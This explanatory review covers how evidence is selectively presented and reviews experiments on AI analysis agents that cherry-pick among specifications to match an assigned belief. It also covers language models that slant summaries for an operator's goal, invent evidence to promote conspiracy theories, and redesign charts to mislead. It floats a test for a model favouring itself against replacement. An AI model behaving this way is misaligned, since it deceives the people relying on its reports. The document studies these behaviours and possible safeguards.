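|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Investigation points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the investigation points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is exactly 50%. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts in a tie, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty. The judge also knows why the prosecutor chose this investigation. With the investigation, the judge is right in 70 cases out of 100 (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), the same number as if they had acquitted everyone without any evidence.

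The judge has all the data, so the prosecutor hasn't misled the judge in the sense of leaving them further from what the full data would support. The prosecutor influenced the decision earlier, by choosing what to investigate. The model exaggerates this power because it allows the prosecutor to design any investigation, but a company that must publish every trial can still choose which outcome to measure, which comparison group to use and how long the trial lasts.

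### Do readers allow for what they can't see?

In the experiments in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple disclosure game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were right on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. Withholding benefited senders because enough receivers gave them the benefit of the doubt, which is the opposite of what the 1981 models predict.

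*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people correct for selection when they know exactly how it works. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the other numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

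In one round, people who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100 and each had an expected value of 70, so the best estimate was (520 + 140) / 6 = 110. Their mean answer was 119. A control group who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number gave a mean answer of 110, so people could do the arithmetic.

Averaged over all eight rounds, participants' answers were about halfway between the correct answer and the one they would have reached by ignoring the hidden numbers. But the largest groups either corrected fully or not at all. Enke found evidence that people often didn't think of the hidden numbers. An on-screen reminder to consider them roughly halved the error. Making the visible numbers harder to average increased the error, even though the hidden ones were just as easy to work out. If this carries over to real reports, a complicated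 table could make readers less likely to ask what is missing from it.

Feedback didn't help in Enke's experiment, although it seems to have helped in the disclosure game. This may be because a receiver who repeatedly sees what was withheld can learn directly that silence means bad news. Enke's participants learned the correct average after each practice round, but not why they had got it wrong.

Professionals make the same mistake. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that the median performance rank of the funds that companies advertised was between the 79th and 100th percentiles. If companies chose the funds at random, it would be near the 50th. In an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised results as if nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. When the company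 was large and well known, a simple cue about the wider set of funds corrected the error, though people's skill at statistical reasoning also mattered. Koehler and Mercer conclude that people understand selection but tend not to think about the funds they aren't shown. This fits Enke's results and suggests that telling readers how many results exist may work better than teaching them statistics.

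Unintended selection can also mislead readers. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) studied an investment game in which people could learn from others' outcomes, and found strong selection neglect. The neglect was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, perhaps because they turn down more bad projects and so leave fewer failures to see. It was milder when investors' information was more correlated.

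### What the choice of wording gives away

It can be rational to respond to a presenter's wording. Sher and McKenzie distinguish logically equivalent descriptions, where each is true whenever the other is, from *information equivalent* descriptions, where a listener learns nothing from the speaker's choice between them. "80% survive" and "20% die" are logically equivalent but often not information equivalent.

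In one experiment, people rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When it came up black three times and white three times, 83% of those whose die had one black side described the result by the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more than expected. In another experiment, people who read about a brilliant research team were much more likely to give its record as a success rate than people who read about a hopeless team with the same record. A listener who hears a success rate therefore has some reason to think well of the team.

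Speakers' wording can also reflect their preferences. Sher and McKenzie gave people full descriptions of the two disease programmes from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe both to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Sher and McKenzie call this evidence preliminary, and their *Framing Effects* leaves open whether inferences from a speaker's wording justify people's responses in choices between risky options.

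Saying that girls are "just as good as boys" at maths implies that boys set the standard, and can lead readers to judge boys more able. In two preregistered experiments with 1,593 people, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested whether readers' inferences help to explain this effect. People who did better on a separate test of spotting such implications were more likely to judge the standard-setting group more able. The link remained after adjusting for several other social and reasoning skills, but it is still a correlation. The effect was weaker among readers who recognised that the sentences had influenced them, but only when the sentences invoked a stereotype they might want to reject. A claim that a new treatment is "as good as" an old one could work in the same way, and readers would have less reason to resist it.

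These inferences are reliable only if the presenter isn't choosing the wording for its effect. In the earlier example, a relative figure raised the chance that the presenter believed in the programme from one in two to two in three. If a company tells all its staff to use relative figures, believers and doubters use them equally often, and the chance should stay at one in two. A reader who doesn't know about the instruction will still put it at two in three.

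## AI systems that choose the analysis

AI agents can now cheaply run the kind of search that lets a presenter pick a favourable result. These agents are language models that write code, run it, read the results and decide what to try next. In experiments by Miao and colleagues, an agent tried 100 specifications and reported one of them in about 15 minutes, for $1.68. At that price, a presenter could commission 100 such reports for $168 and publish only the most favourable.

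### Opposing beliefs, same data

Miao and colleagues tested whether giving an agent a belief changes what it reports. They chose four questions on which researchers have disagreed:

- Does immigration raise or lower support for the welfare state?
- Is coffee good or bad for people's health?
- Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?
- Is the balance between two groups of gut bacteria linked to body mass index?

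For each question, 20 agents received a short statement of one belief and 20 received the opposite. The beliefs about immigration and coffee differed on the direction of the effect, and those for the other two questions differed on whether there was an effect. Every agent was told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked for a particular result. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each worked through ten rounds of ten specifications, able to see its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 as its main finding.

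Agents with opposing beliefs reported different results on all four questions. On immigration, they estimated how much support for welfare changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants, and the two sides' average estimates were 2.0 percentage points apart. Human teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same survey data, making the agents' gap 72% as large. In statistical significance, the agents' average z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error) were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

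The 72% depends on a disputed benchmark. Auspurg and Brüderl deny that the human data show an effect of ideology. They ran 84 models and could not distinguish the effect from zero in 81 of them, according to the commentary *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. If the human gap is partly chance, the percentage means little. The agents' gap is better evidence that belief has an effect, because the experimenters assigned the beliefs and kept everything else the same.

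Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. Agents with opposing beliefs still differed by 0.8 percentage points, two-fifths of the gap in the real data. Shuffled data contain chance patterns in both directions, and an agent that tries 100 specifications can find some that support its belief.

### Exploration and selection

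Miao and colleagues logged every specification, so they could see when the two sides diverged. The gap between the sides was close to zero on all four questions in the first round, widened over the next nine, and widened again when each agent picked its final result. Belief therefore influenced both which analyses the agents tried (*exploration*) and which one they reported (*selection*).

Specifications that measured immigration by the number of immigrants already in a country tended to give negative estimates, while those that used recent arrivals tended to give positive ones. The odds that a specification used recent arrivals were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration ones. The two sides also interpreted similar estimates differently. After simple regressions gave mostly negative estimates, an anti-immigration agent took them as consistent evidence that immigration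 reduces support for welfare. A pro-immigration agent attributed similar estimates to other differences between countries and then adjusted for them.

If G₁ and G₁₀ are the gaps between the two sides' average estimates in rounds 1 and 10, and G is the gap between their final reports, Miao and colleagues divide the change into

exploration = G₁₀ − G₁

selection = G − G₁₀

They found that exploration and selection both contributed substantially on all four questions. The split probably understates selection, because the agents could pick from any round, not just the last. In an invented example, the gap rises steadily from 0 in round 1 to 12 in round 10, and is 20 in the final reports. By the formulas, exploration accounts for 12 and selection for 8. But agents that picked at random from all 100 specifications would have produced an average gap of only 6, so deliberate picking added 14.

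A safeguard that made an agent publish all 100 results would deal with selection but not with exploration, since those results would already lean towards the agent's belief.

### When belief alone does little

Bertran and colleagues found a much weaker effect of belief in a larger experiment, with 4,946 runs across four models and three datasets. The datasets were the football data on red cards and skin colour, a randomised trial of how AI assistance affects programmers' speed, and American election surveys that include questions on television news. Each agent had one of five personas: neutral, sceptical of the hypothesis, favourable to it, or one of two that sought to confirm it.

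The sceptical persona and the most confirmation-seeking one differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, in the share of their reports that supported the hypothesis. The difference between the sceptical and favourable personas, which held beliefs but did not set out to confirm them, was modest by comparison. Other researchers have also pushed analysis agents into inflating their estimates, as Balani and Panda (2026) describe in *Reporting Under Pressure*.

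The two experiments differed in several ways that might explain why belief mattered more in the first.

| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 100 specifications over ten rounds | No required number, at most an hour |
| Statement of belief | At the start, with a reminder each round | At the start |
| Quantity to estimate | Chosen by the agent | Fixed in advance |
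| Result compared | Size of the estimate | Whether the report supported the hypothesis |
| Reviewer's material | Summary of the final analysis | Full transcript of the run |

The amount of searching most likely explains the difference. In Miao and colleagues' first round, agents with opposing beliefs barely differed, so an experiment that stopped there would have suggested that belief didn't matter. The repeated reminders may have added to the effect. Fixing the quantity in advance probably matters less, because Miao and colleagues did that in a second version of the immigration experiment and the gap remained. The stricter review doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Bertran and colleagues' auditor, another AI model, rejected 21% to 23% of runs for each persona (neutral, sceptical and favourable), and removing those runs changed the results little.

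The results are also on different scales. A belief could shift many estimates slightly without changing many verdicts, or change the verdicts without shifting the estimates. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found the second pattern. When they told Claude Code to look for evidence for the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy, the share of its runs that endorsed the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. Its estimates stayed essentially the same, so a reader who checked only the estimates would have found nothing wrong. The agent had left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict instead of loosening it.

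Alizadeh and colleagues also tested belief alone, using 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex on the same immigration data. An anti-immigration view changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or their verdicts. This seems to conflict with Miao and colleagues' result, but the test was less likely to find a difference. It compared agents that had a belief with agents that had none, which would show roughly half the difference between agents with opposing beliefs. It also counted all of an agent's estimates, not just one chosen as its main finding, so selection could affect the results less. The models were also newer and may be harder to sway.

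Together, the experiments suggest that a stated belief matters most when an agent searches for a long time and then must choose one result. Researchers could test this by giving otherwise identical agents 10, 100 or 1,000 specifications to try.

### What a reviewer can see

An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 one-sided reports (86%) in Miao and colleagues' experiment, and the gaps described above come only from those 137. The pass rate was this high partly because another agent had already checked each analysis for major errors and corrected its statistical inference where necessary. Pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs.

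Human experts were somewhat stricter. Three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics rated each of 40 reports without knowing that an AI had produced them. A majority passed 31 of the 40, and the average reviewer passed 69%. But the reviewers often disagreed about which analyses were flawed. The AI reviewer's verdict matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%), but much of that could be chance, since two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would agree about 70% of the time. The high pass rates show that one-sided analyses can get through review, but are weaker evidence that the analyses were sound.

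The reviewers saw a summary of the data, outcome, controls, statistical model and method of calculating standard errors, so they could judge whether the analysis was a reasonable way to answer the question. They could not see the agent's belief, the 99 specifications it had set aside, or their results. The example summaries that Miao and colleagues published leave out even the estimate, which a reader of an ordinary paper would see.

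Final reports also leave out details of the analysis they do describe. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared the code with the written reports for 204 of Bertran and colleagues' runs on the football data. About 64% of the decisions in the code could be recovered from the agents' reports, compared with about 53% for 19 human teams that had analysed the same data. About 7% to 9% of decisions did not appear in the text at all, and the reports presumably described others too vaguely to identify. A reviewer who has the code can find these decisions, but the final script may not contain analyses that the agent tried and dropped.

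A full transcript shows an auditor much more. Bertran and colleagues' auditor could see every command and result, and it rejected 53% of the runs from one confirmation-seeking persona and 57% from the other. It often noted that those agents had searched through specifications or overstated their conclusions. Those personas behaved more blatantly than Miao and colleagues' agents, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show how much the transcript helped. Removing the rejected runs narrowed but did not eliminate the differences between personas.

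Even a complete transcript covers only one run. A presenter who commissions 100 runs can publish the most favorable one with its full log, and a reviewer would see an agent that worked carefully and reported what it found. To detect this selection, the reviewer would need a record of every run, kept by someone other than the presenter.

### The m-value

The m-value, which shows how unusual a reported result is among other plausible analyses, is meant to help when that record is missing. A p-value describes what would happen if researchers collected new data and kept the analysis the same, while an m-value describes what would happen if they kept the data and drew a new analysis. Miao and colleagues define it as

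m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t), Pr(T ≥ t)}

Here t is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that pass review. If 15 of 1,000 such analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 2 × 0.015, or 0.03. Doubling the smaller tail allows for unusually low results as well as unusually high ones, as in an ordinary two-sided test.

The *Agentic Bootstrap* procedure generates those other analyses. For the immigration question, Miao and colleagues ran 20 pro-immigration agents, 20 anti-immigration agents and 20 with no stated belief, for about $100 in total. The agents produced roughly 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed the checks and review. The middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so an analyst could have reported either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The corresponding range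 of effect sizes was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so a reader who relied on one published interval would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

The m-value can flag a result even when it is highly statistically significant. One human team reported a z-statistic of −12.2, which would be almost impossible by chance if its model were right, but the result's m-value was 0.03. Among the human teams' statistically significant results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'.

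A low m-value shows that a result is unusual, not that it is wrong. The only analyst to spot a fault in the data may get a very different answer from everyone else and be right. The m-value also depends on which analysts supply the results used for comparison. Two-thirds of the agents in the immigration reference set had been given strong views, which probably widened the range of results and made extreme claims look more ordinary. A presenter who could choose the mix of agents could raise the m-value of a favoured result without changing the result.

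### If the agents share a bias

The m-value is unreliable if all the agents overlook the same reasonable method. Suppose half of all sound analyses use method A and half use method B. Method A gives z-statistics around 0 and method B gives them around 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A result of 3 is ordinary, with an m-value of 0.50. If the agents never use method B, the same result gets an m-value of 0.003, and a reader might wrongly suspect the analyst of cherry-picking it.

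A mistake shared by all the agents can also make a bad result look typical. In the earlier example, the drug works by lowering blood pressure, so adjusting for blood pressure is a mistake. If every agent made it, an analyst who did the same would get a high m-value, and one who avoided it would look like an outlier. Running more agents wouldn't help, because they would repeat the error.

There is good evidence that agents overlook methods people use. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about trading in a US stock fund. All 150 estimated change over time by fitting a trend line, whereas 58% of human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had used relative changes instead. The wording of the task may have encouraged trend lines, so the agents' habits may not fully explain the difference. In the immigration data, about 20% of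 the human specifications used a type of model that Miao and colleagues' agents never produced.

Different companies' models can also give very different reference sets. Gao and Xiao asked how trading volume had changed. An analyst can measure volume in dollars or in shares, and only 60 of the 150 Claude agents used shares, compared with 34 of 35 Codex agents. The remaining Codex agent used dollars and found growth of 5.8% a year, almost exactly the median of the Claude agents' estimates. That estimate's m-value would be close to 1 against the Claude agents but about 0.06 (2/35) against the Codex agents, assuming no other Codex agent found faster growth.

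On the immigration question, changing the model made much less difference. Miao and colleagues rebuilt the reference set with Codex, and the new set agreed with the original on 93% of the judgments about whether a human result's m-value was below 0.05. One model's quirks are therefore unlikely to explain the findings, but the two models could share blind spots. Bertran and colleagues warn that models may inherit such blind spots from their training data.

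Letting agents review each other's work may not help either. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, written AI reviews led 42% of agents to change their measure but left the spread of results almost the same. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced disagreement among those using similar measures, mainly through imitation. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents that have seen each other's reports is therefore poor evidence that they have found the right method.

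Gao and Xiao propose listing the analysis options instead of counting how often agents choose them. One agent lists the possible choices for a published study, and a second rejects the invalid ones before anyone has seen an estimate. Other agents then run and check the remaining combinations. A method that only a few agents would pick can get as much weight as a popular one. They tried this on ten published papers, at a median cost of $56 each. The share of valid specifications that kept both the direction and the significance of the main published result ranged from 0% to 78% across the papers. The papers were not a random sample, so these figures don't show how robust published research is in general.

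A list can still omit a method that none of the agents proposes, so human specialists would need to add their own options before the analysis begins. Calculating a separate m-value for each company's models in Agentic Bootstrap would at least reveal cases like trading volume, where the answer depends on which agents supply the comparison.

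## AI systems that summarise evidence for a decision

A language model that summarises fixed evidence still chooses which facts to include and how to order and word them. A summary could be slanted because the *operator*, the company or person that sets up the system and writes its standing instructions, gave the model a goal such as raising sales. The model may instead have learned habits from human text that slant the summary, or it may have an aim of its own that the slant serves. An operator can delete an instruction, but changing a model's habits usually takes retraining or extra instructions, and an aim of the model's own has to be detected before anyone can correct it.

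### When the operator has a goal

The clearest evidence is about operators' goals. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 configurations of eight models on 160 invented decisions in finance, health care, law and five other fields. Each scenario had a recipient, such as a family choosing health insurance, and six facts, three for the option and three against. The models wrote one summary under a neutral instruction and another in a role with a goal, such as an enrolment specialist for a programme that aims to enrol more families. The facts and their order were the same both times, and no instruction asked for deception.

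In the insurance example, the neutral summary gave the maximum out-of-pocket cost as $8,900 a year, while the goal-directed summary gave it as "just $8,900". The plan covers out-of-network care only in listed emergencies, which the goal-directed summary described as an "emergency safety net". Both summaries included all six facts, but the goal-directed one added a claim that the restriction kept premiums low, which none of the facts supported.

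Giannouris and colleagues scored every summary on five measures and subtracted the neutral score from the goal-directed one. The last column shows the average difference across the 12 configurations.

| Measure | How it is calculated | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Share of favourable facts included, minus share of adverse facts included | 0.006 |
| Emphasis | (Text on favourable facts − text on adverse facts) / text on both | 0.056 |
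| Ordering | Share of favourable–adverse pairs with the favourable fact first (a tie counts as half) | 0.106 |
| Specificity | Share of the numbers in the facts that the summary leaves out | 0.016 |
| Framing | Average of 1 for wording that favours the goal, 0 for neutral and −1 for wording that works against it | 0.202 |

Three favourable and three adverse facts can be paired in nine ways, one of each kind per pair, so the ordering result is equivalent to the favourable fact moving ahead of the adverse one in about one pair in nine. The framing result is equivalent to the wording changing from neutral to favourable for about one fact in five. Framing shifted significantly in all 12 configurations and ordering in 11. Emphasis also changed, with favourable facts taking up about 3 percentage points more of the text.

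Models left out 0.4% of adverse facts under the neutral instruction and 1.5% when they had a goal. The omission rate nearly quadrupled, but the models still included about 98.5% of the adverse facts. A checker who looked only for missing facts would find nothing wrong with most of the summaries.

Larger models and those that reasoned before answering were not reliably more neutral. Reasoning raised DeepSeek v4's average slant score across the five measures from 0.064 to 0.114, the highest of any model, but lowered Qwen3 32B's from 0.078 to 0.067. GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest score, at 0.042. The slant was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero in law for most models, perhaps because legal writing is usually more cautious.

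The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. A small model, Qwen3-8B, judged the wording and agreed with a human check on 79 of 100 examples. When a different model did the judging, the framing effect rose from 0.185 to 0.294 for one tested model and from 0.234 to 0.315 for another. The neutral instruction also included a sentence restricting models to the facts provided, which the goal-directed instruction lacked. Deleting that sentence shrank the ordering effect in both models tested this way, but the effect remained significant.

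### Human ratings, a safeguard and missing numbers

To see whether people noticed the slant, Giannouris and colleagues had two annotators compare 50 pairs of summaries, the 25 with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest. The annotators had all six facts but didn't know which summary came from which instruction. They judged that the goal-directed summary gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of judgments on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring pairs, which suggests the scores reflect a slant that people can see. But a real reader gets one summary and no list of facts, and the annotators made no decisions of their own.

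Giannouris and colleagues reduced the slant by telling two small models to avoid framing bias and cover every fact without softening or amplifying any. The framing effect fell by about 65% in Qwen3-8B and 63% in Llama 3.1 8B. The ordering effect halved in Llama and slightly reversed in Qwen. An operator who wants a slanted summary has no reason to add this instruction, so the safeguard would work best if the model's developer built it in.

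JANUS has little to do with statistics. Only 17% of the favourable facts and 27% of the adverse ones contain a number, and the benchmark doesn't test whether models switch between relative and absolute risk. Suppose a model told to raise sign-ups changed "serious failures fell from 4 to 2 per 10,000 site-years" to "serious failures halved". The specificity score would count the missing numbers, but it would count the same loss if the model had written "serious failures fell". Relative figures make people more favourable to a treatment, so this switch could do a lot to advance the model's goal. Researchers could test for it by adding risks with and without the treatment to the six facts.

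### Slant without a goal

Models also change the slant of a text even when nobody has given them a goal. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that models changed the framing of the source in about one in five summaries and focused too heavily on its opening in about one in 20. According to Giannouris and colleagues, the same research showed that altered summaries can change people's decisions. A company could therefore give its staff slanted summaries even if it had no interest in the outcome.

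One possible explanation is that models learned from people who describe risks loosely. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four chatbots what percentage doctors mean by words such as "rare" and "common".

| Term | European Commission guidance | People's average estimate | Chatbots' average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10% | 4% |
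| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% | 12% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 59% | 36% |

A patient who asked a chatbot about a "rare" side effect could get an answer at least 40 times too high. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models' estimates were closer to lay people's than to the guidance. But for "common", Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimate of 16.5% and Grok 2.0's of 24.5% were both nearer to the guidance's upper limit of 10% than to lay people's estimate of 59%. When their answers were unrestricted, the chatbots often gave no number. ChatGPT-4o omitted it from 94% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 31%. Chatbots were more likely to omit the number when the patient sounded anxious or the illness was severe.

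Newer models can be much better at choosing words for a probability, but not at describing how certain it is. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities. For each set, the models picked one of seven terms for how likely an event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The score, out of 1, was higher if a model matched stronger words to higher numbers and if it used the full range of words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. Giving the models the summary statistics directly didn't help, so they seem to struggle with choosing the words, not with the arithmetic.

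The low certainty scores may exaggerate the problem. For a risk near 50%, the least certain predictions had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the most certain had one of about 3. A model could reasonably describe all of these as "somewhat certain", but it would score lower for not using "completely uncertain". GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured uncertainty by the spread of the predictions. They suggest that the models' poor habits may come from human writing, but neither they nor Jackson and colleagues varied the training text to test this.

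### Chatbots and cancer screening

A summary can also fail decision-makers by leaving out numbers they need. In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025), 300 British adults asked a chatbot about breast or prostate cancer screening, using up to four messages each. Raters scored the answers on two scales for evidence-based health information. Both scales include marks for stating the benefits and harms in numbers and for describing the quality of the evidence. To get full marks for explaining a positive test result, an answer had to give the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease.

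The answers earned about 17% of the possible marks on one scale and 13% on the other. Both figures probably understate how well the chatbots did. The first scale was designed for brochures and websites, and includes items such as authorship and suitable graphics. On the second, 18 of the 27 points depended on information about a specific test, but participants had been told to ask about screening in general. The scores also measure how much information was missing, not whether the answers favoured or opposed screening.

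The questions people asked made a large difference to the answers. In a separate experiment, Rebitschek and colleagues wrote the questions themselves, ranging from vague requests for "the advantage" of screening to requests for its absolute effect. Better-informed questions got better answers, but ChatGPT and Gemini scored less than half of the possible marks even with the best questions. Lay users' messages had a median length of seven words. Some participants received a short reminder to find out their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely those were. The reminder improved the answers moderately, accounting for about 4% to 5% of the variation in scores.

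These results are from 2024 and cover GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large, which are now badly out of date. Newer models may well include more of the numbers without being asked. The later experiments on probability words can't show whether this is true, because they test a much narrower skill.

### A model's own aim

None of these experiments can show whether a model slants summaries for an aim of its own. JANUS measures the difference between two summaries by the same model, so it would miss a slant that appeared equally in both. Giannouris and colleagues also do not try to infer what a model believes. A slant under a neutral instruction, such as the reframing that Alessa and colleagues found, could in principle come from an aim, but habit is a simpler explanation.

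Researchers could look for such an aim by giving the model a stake in the decision. They could ask it to summarise evidence on whether a company should replace it with a rival, then swap the two models' names and leave the evidence unchanged. If the model consistently favoured whichever system had its own name, that would be a warning sign but not proof, since it could have learned from advertising to praise its own brand.

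### Persuasion with true claims

A model can persuade people of something false while using mostly true claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with GPT-4o. When the model argued for the theory without restrictions, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When it was told to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by 4.6 points. That instruction made little difference when the model argued against the theory, as belief fell by 11.0 points with it and 12.9 without it.

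The limit worked partly because the model failed to argue for the theory as assigned in about 15% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those conversations. When it did make the case, it was still about 64% as persuasive as the unrestricted model. About 6% of its claims were false despite the instruction, so this was not a pure test of persuasion with true statements. But in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 5.1 points. The limit removed much of the effect but not all of it, as the ban on false sales claims did in the earlier example.

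Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people and AI models argue for assigned answers to questions about science, logic and probability. The persuaders made misleading statements without making any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%).

The denominator includes many conversations in which the persuader was defending the right answer and had no need to mislead. Excluding them would raise the share to about 3% at most, which is still low. However, the AI persuaders had explicit permission to lie, the wrong answers were often hard to defend with facts, and raters agreed poorly on which statements were misleading. The result suggests that persuaders who are free to lie usually do. Costello and colleagues tested what happens when a model is told not to lie, which is the situation a company faces if it wants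 to avoid publishing false claims.

Changes in belief don't always lead to changes in behaviour. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues let newer models invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, but people became at most slightly more willing to share posts supporting them. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

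### Warning users

A short warning can make people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a model set up to change their views. Some first read a warning that operators can instruct models to persuade and that models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by about 48%. Also telling people which side the model would argue for had no significant further effect.

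The warning's effect looks less impressive in absolute terms. It reduced the shift by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, while people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points. That is a reduction of about a quarter, not a half, probably because the two calculations weight the topics and experiments differently. Trust in AI did not fall significantly, but the experiments didn't test whether a warning also makes people ignore good advice, because the model was trying to persuade them in every conversation.

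More detailed warnings may lower trust without helping people decide when to rely on a model. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with cards explaining particular risks of using AI for health information. Among 500 Americans, the cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. People's confidence in judging when to use AI stayed about the same, at 3.97 with the disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards. The study did not measure whether those judgments were right, so the cards could have improved them without raising confidence.

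Neither kind of warning gives readers the missing facts, so someone who distrusts the claim that a programme "halves serious failures" still can't work out the baseline risk. The reminder that Rebitschek and colleagues tested seems more useful in that respect, because it prompts people to ask for the information they need.

### Relying on the same system over time

People who use a model repeatedly may learn how far to trust it, but only if they find out when it was wrong. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people had four conversations with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. In a fifth conversation, the assistant tried to talk them out of a correct answer they were confident about.

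| Share who accepted the wrong answer | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

The assistant's record made no significant difference when people received no feedback. Those who did receive it learned to resist the bad assistant, but a good record made them more vulnerable to wrong advice. An operator could therefore build trust with balanced summaries on minor questions, then slant the summary on the question that mattered most.

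Officials and executives often get little feedback on their decisions. If a minister approves a programme after reading a slanted briefing, the programme's results may take years to arrive, and nobody will know what would have happened without it. None of these experiments followed officials or executives who relied on a model's numerical briefings for real decisions over months. They might do better than the participants, since they may know the subject well and have staff who can check the figures. But health authority members in England were more willing to fund programmes when they saw relative figures, so experience with budgets doesn't remove the effect of presentation.

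To test how a model's goal affects decisions, researchers could give one group of officials briefings from a neutral model and a second group briefings on the same series of decisions from a model with a goal. They could then compare both groups' choices with those of a third group that had the full data. The test would need to run long enough to show whether officials noticed the slant, and whether they asked for the baseline risks when a briefing left them out.

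## Language models that draw and check charts and statistical claims

Language models draw charts by writing plotting code, which involves the same choices of axis, scale and chart type that a human presenter makes. They also read charts for people who want a quick answer, so one model can produce a misleading chart that another misinterprets.

In *ChartAttack*, Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) had models redesign bar and line charts to lead readers to a particular wrong answer without changing the data. Another 19 models then answered questions about the original and redesigned charts. The redesign lowered their accuracy by an average of 17.2 percentage points on the main set of charts, and by 11.5 and 12.3 points on two other sets.

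The charts misled people too. In a study of 48 people, two groups began with ordinary charts, and one then switched to misleading ones. The group that switched answered 71.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.3% in the other group. The paper also reports this as 73% lower odds of a correct answer, which sounds much worse than a difference of 16 percentage points.

The 17.2-point figure probably overstates the effect on typical charts, because the test questions came from a collection that kept only those where a misleading redesign had already fooled at least two of three earlier models. Having a model choose the misleading designs also added little to the effect. One of the 19 models lost 25.3 points when a model chose the designs and 22.7 when a program chose them at random.

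Telling open coding models not to distort charts made no difference in three tests. The models produced working distortions between 73% and 99% of the time, with or without the instruction. These tests don't show whether the leading companies' models would comply.

### Which designs mislead models

The table shows results for the main set of charts. The last column counts only answers that changed from the right one to the specific wrong one the redesign was meant to produce.

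| Design | Fall in accuracy (points) | Right answers that became the intended wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Too many stacked layers | 41.5 | 20.0% |
| 3D effect | 30.6 | 10.7% |
| Inverted axis | 19.4 | 15.6% |
| Logarithmic scale | 18.8 | 6.9% |
| Marks out of proportion to values | 18.8 | 9.6% |
| Unsuitable line chart | 9.0 | 6.5% |
| Dual axes | 1.4 | 10.9% |
| Poor colours | −0.4 (a rise) | 1.2% |

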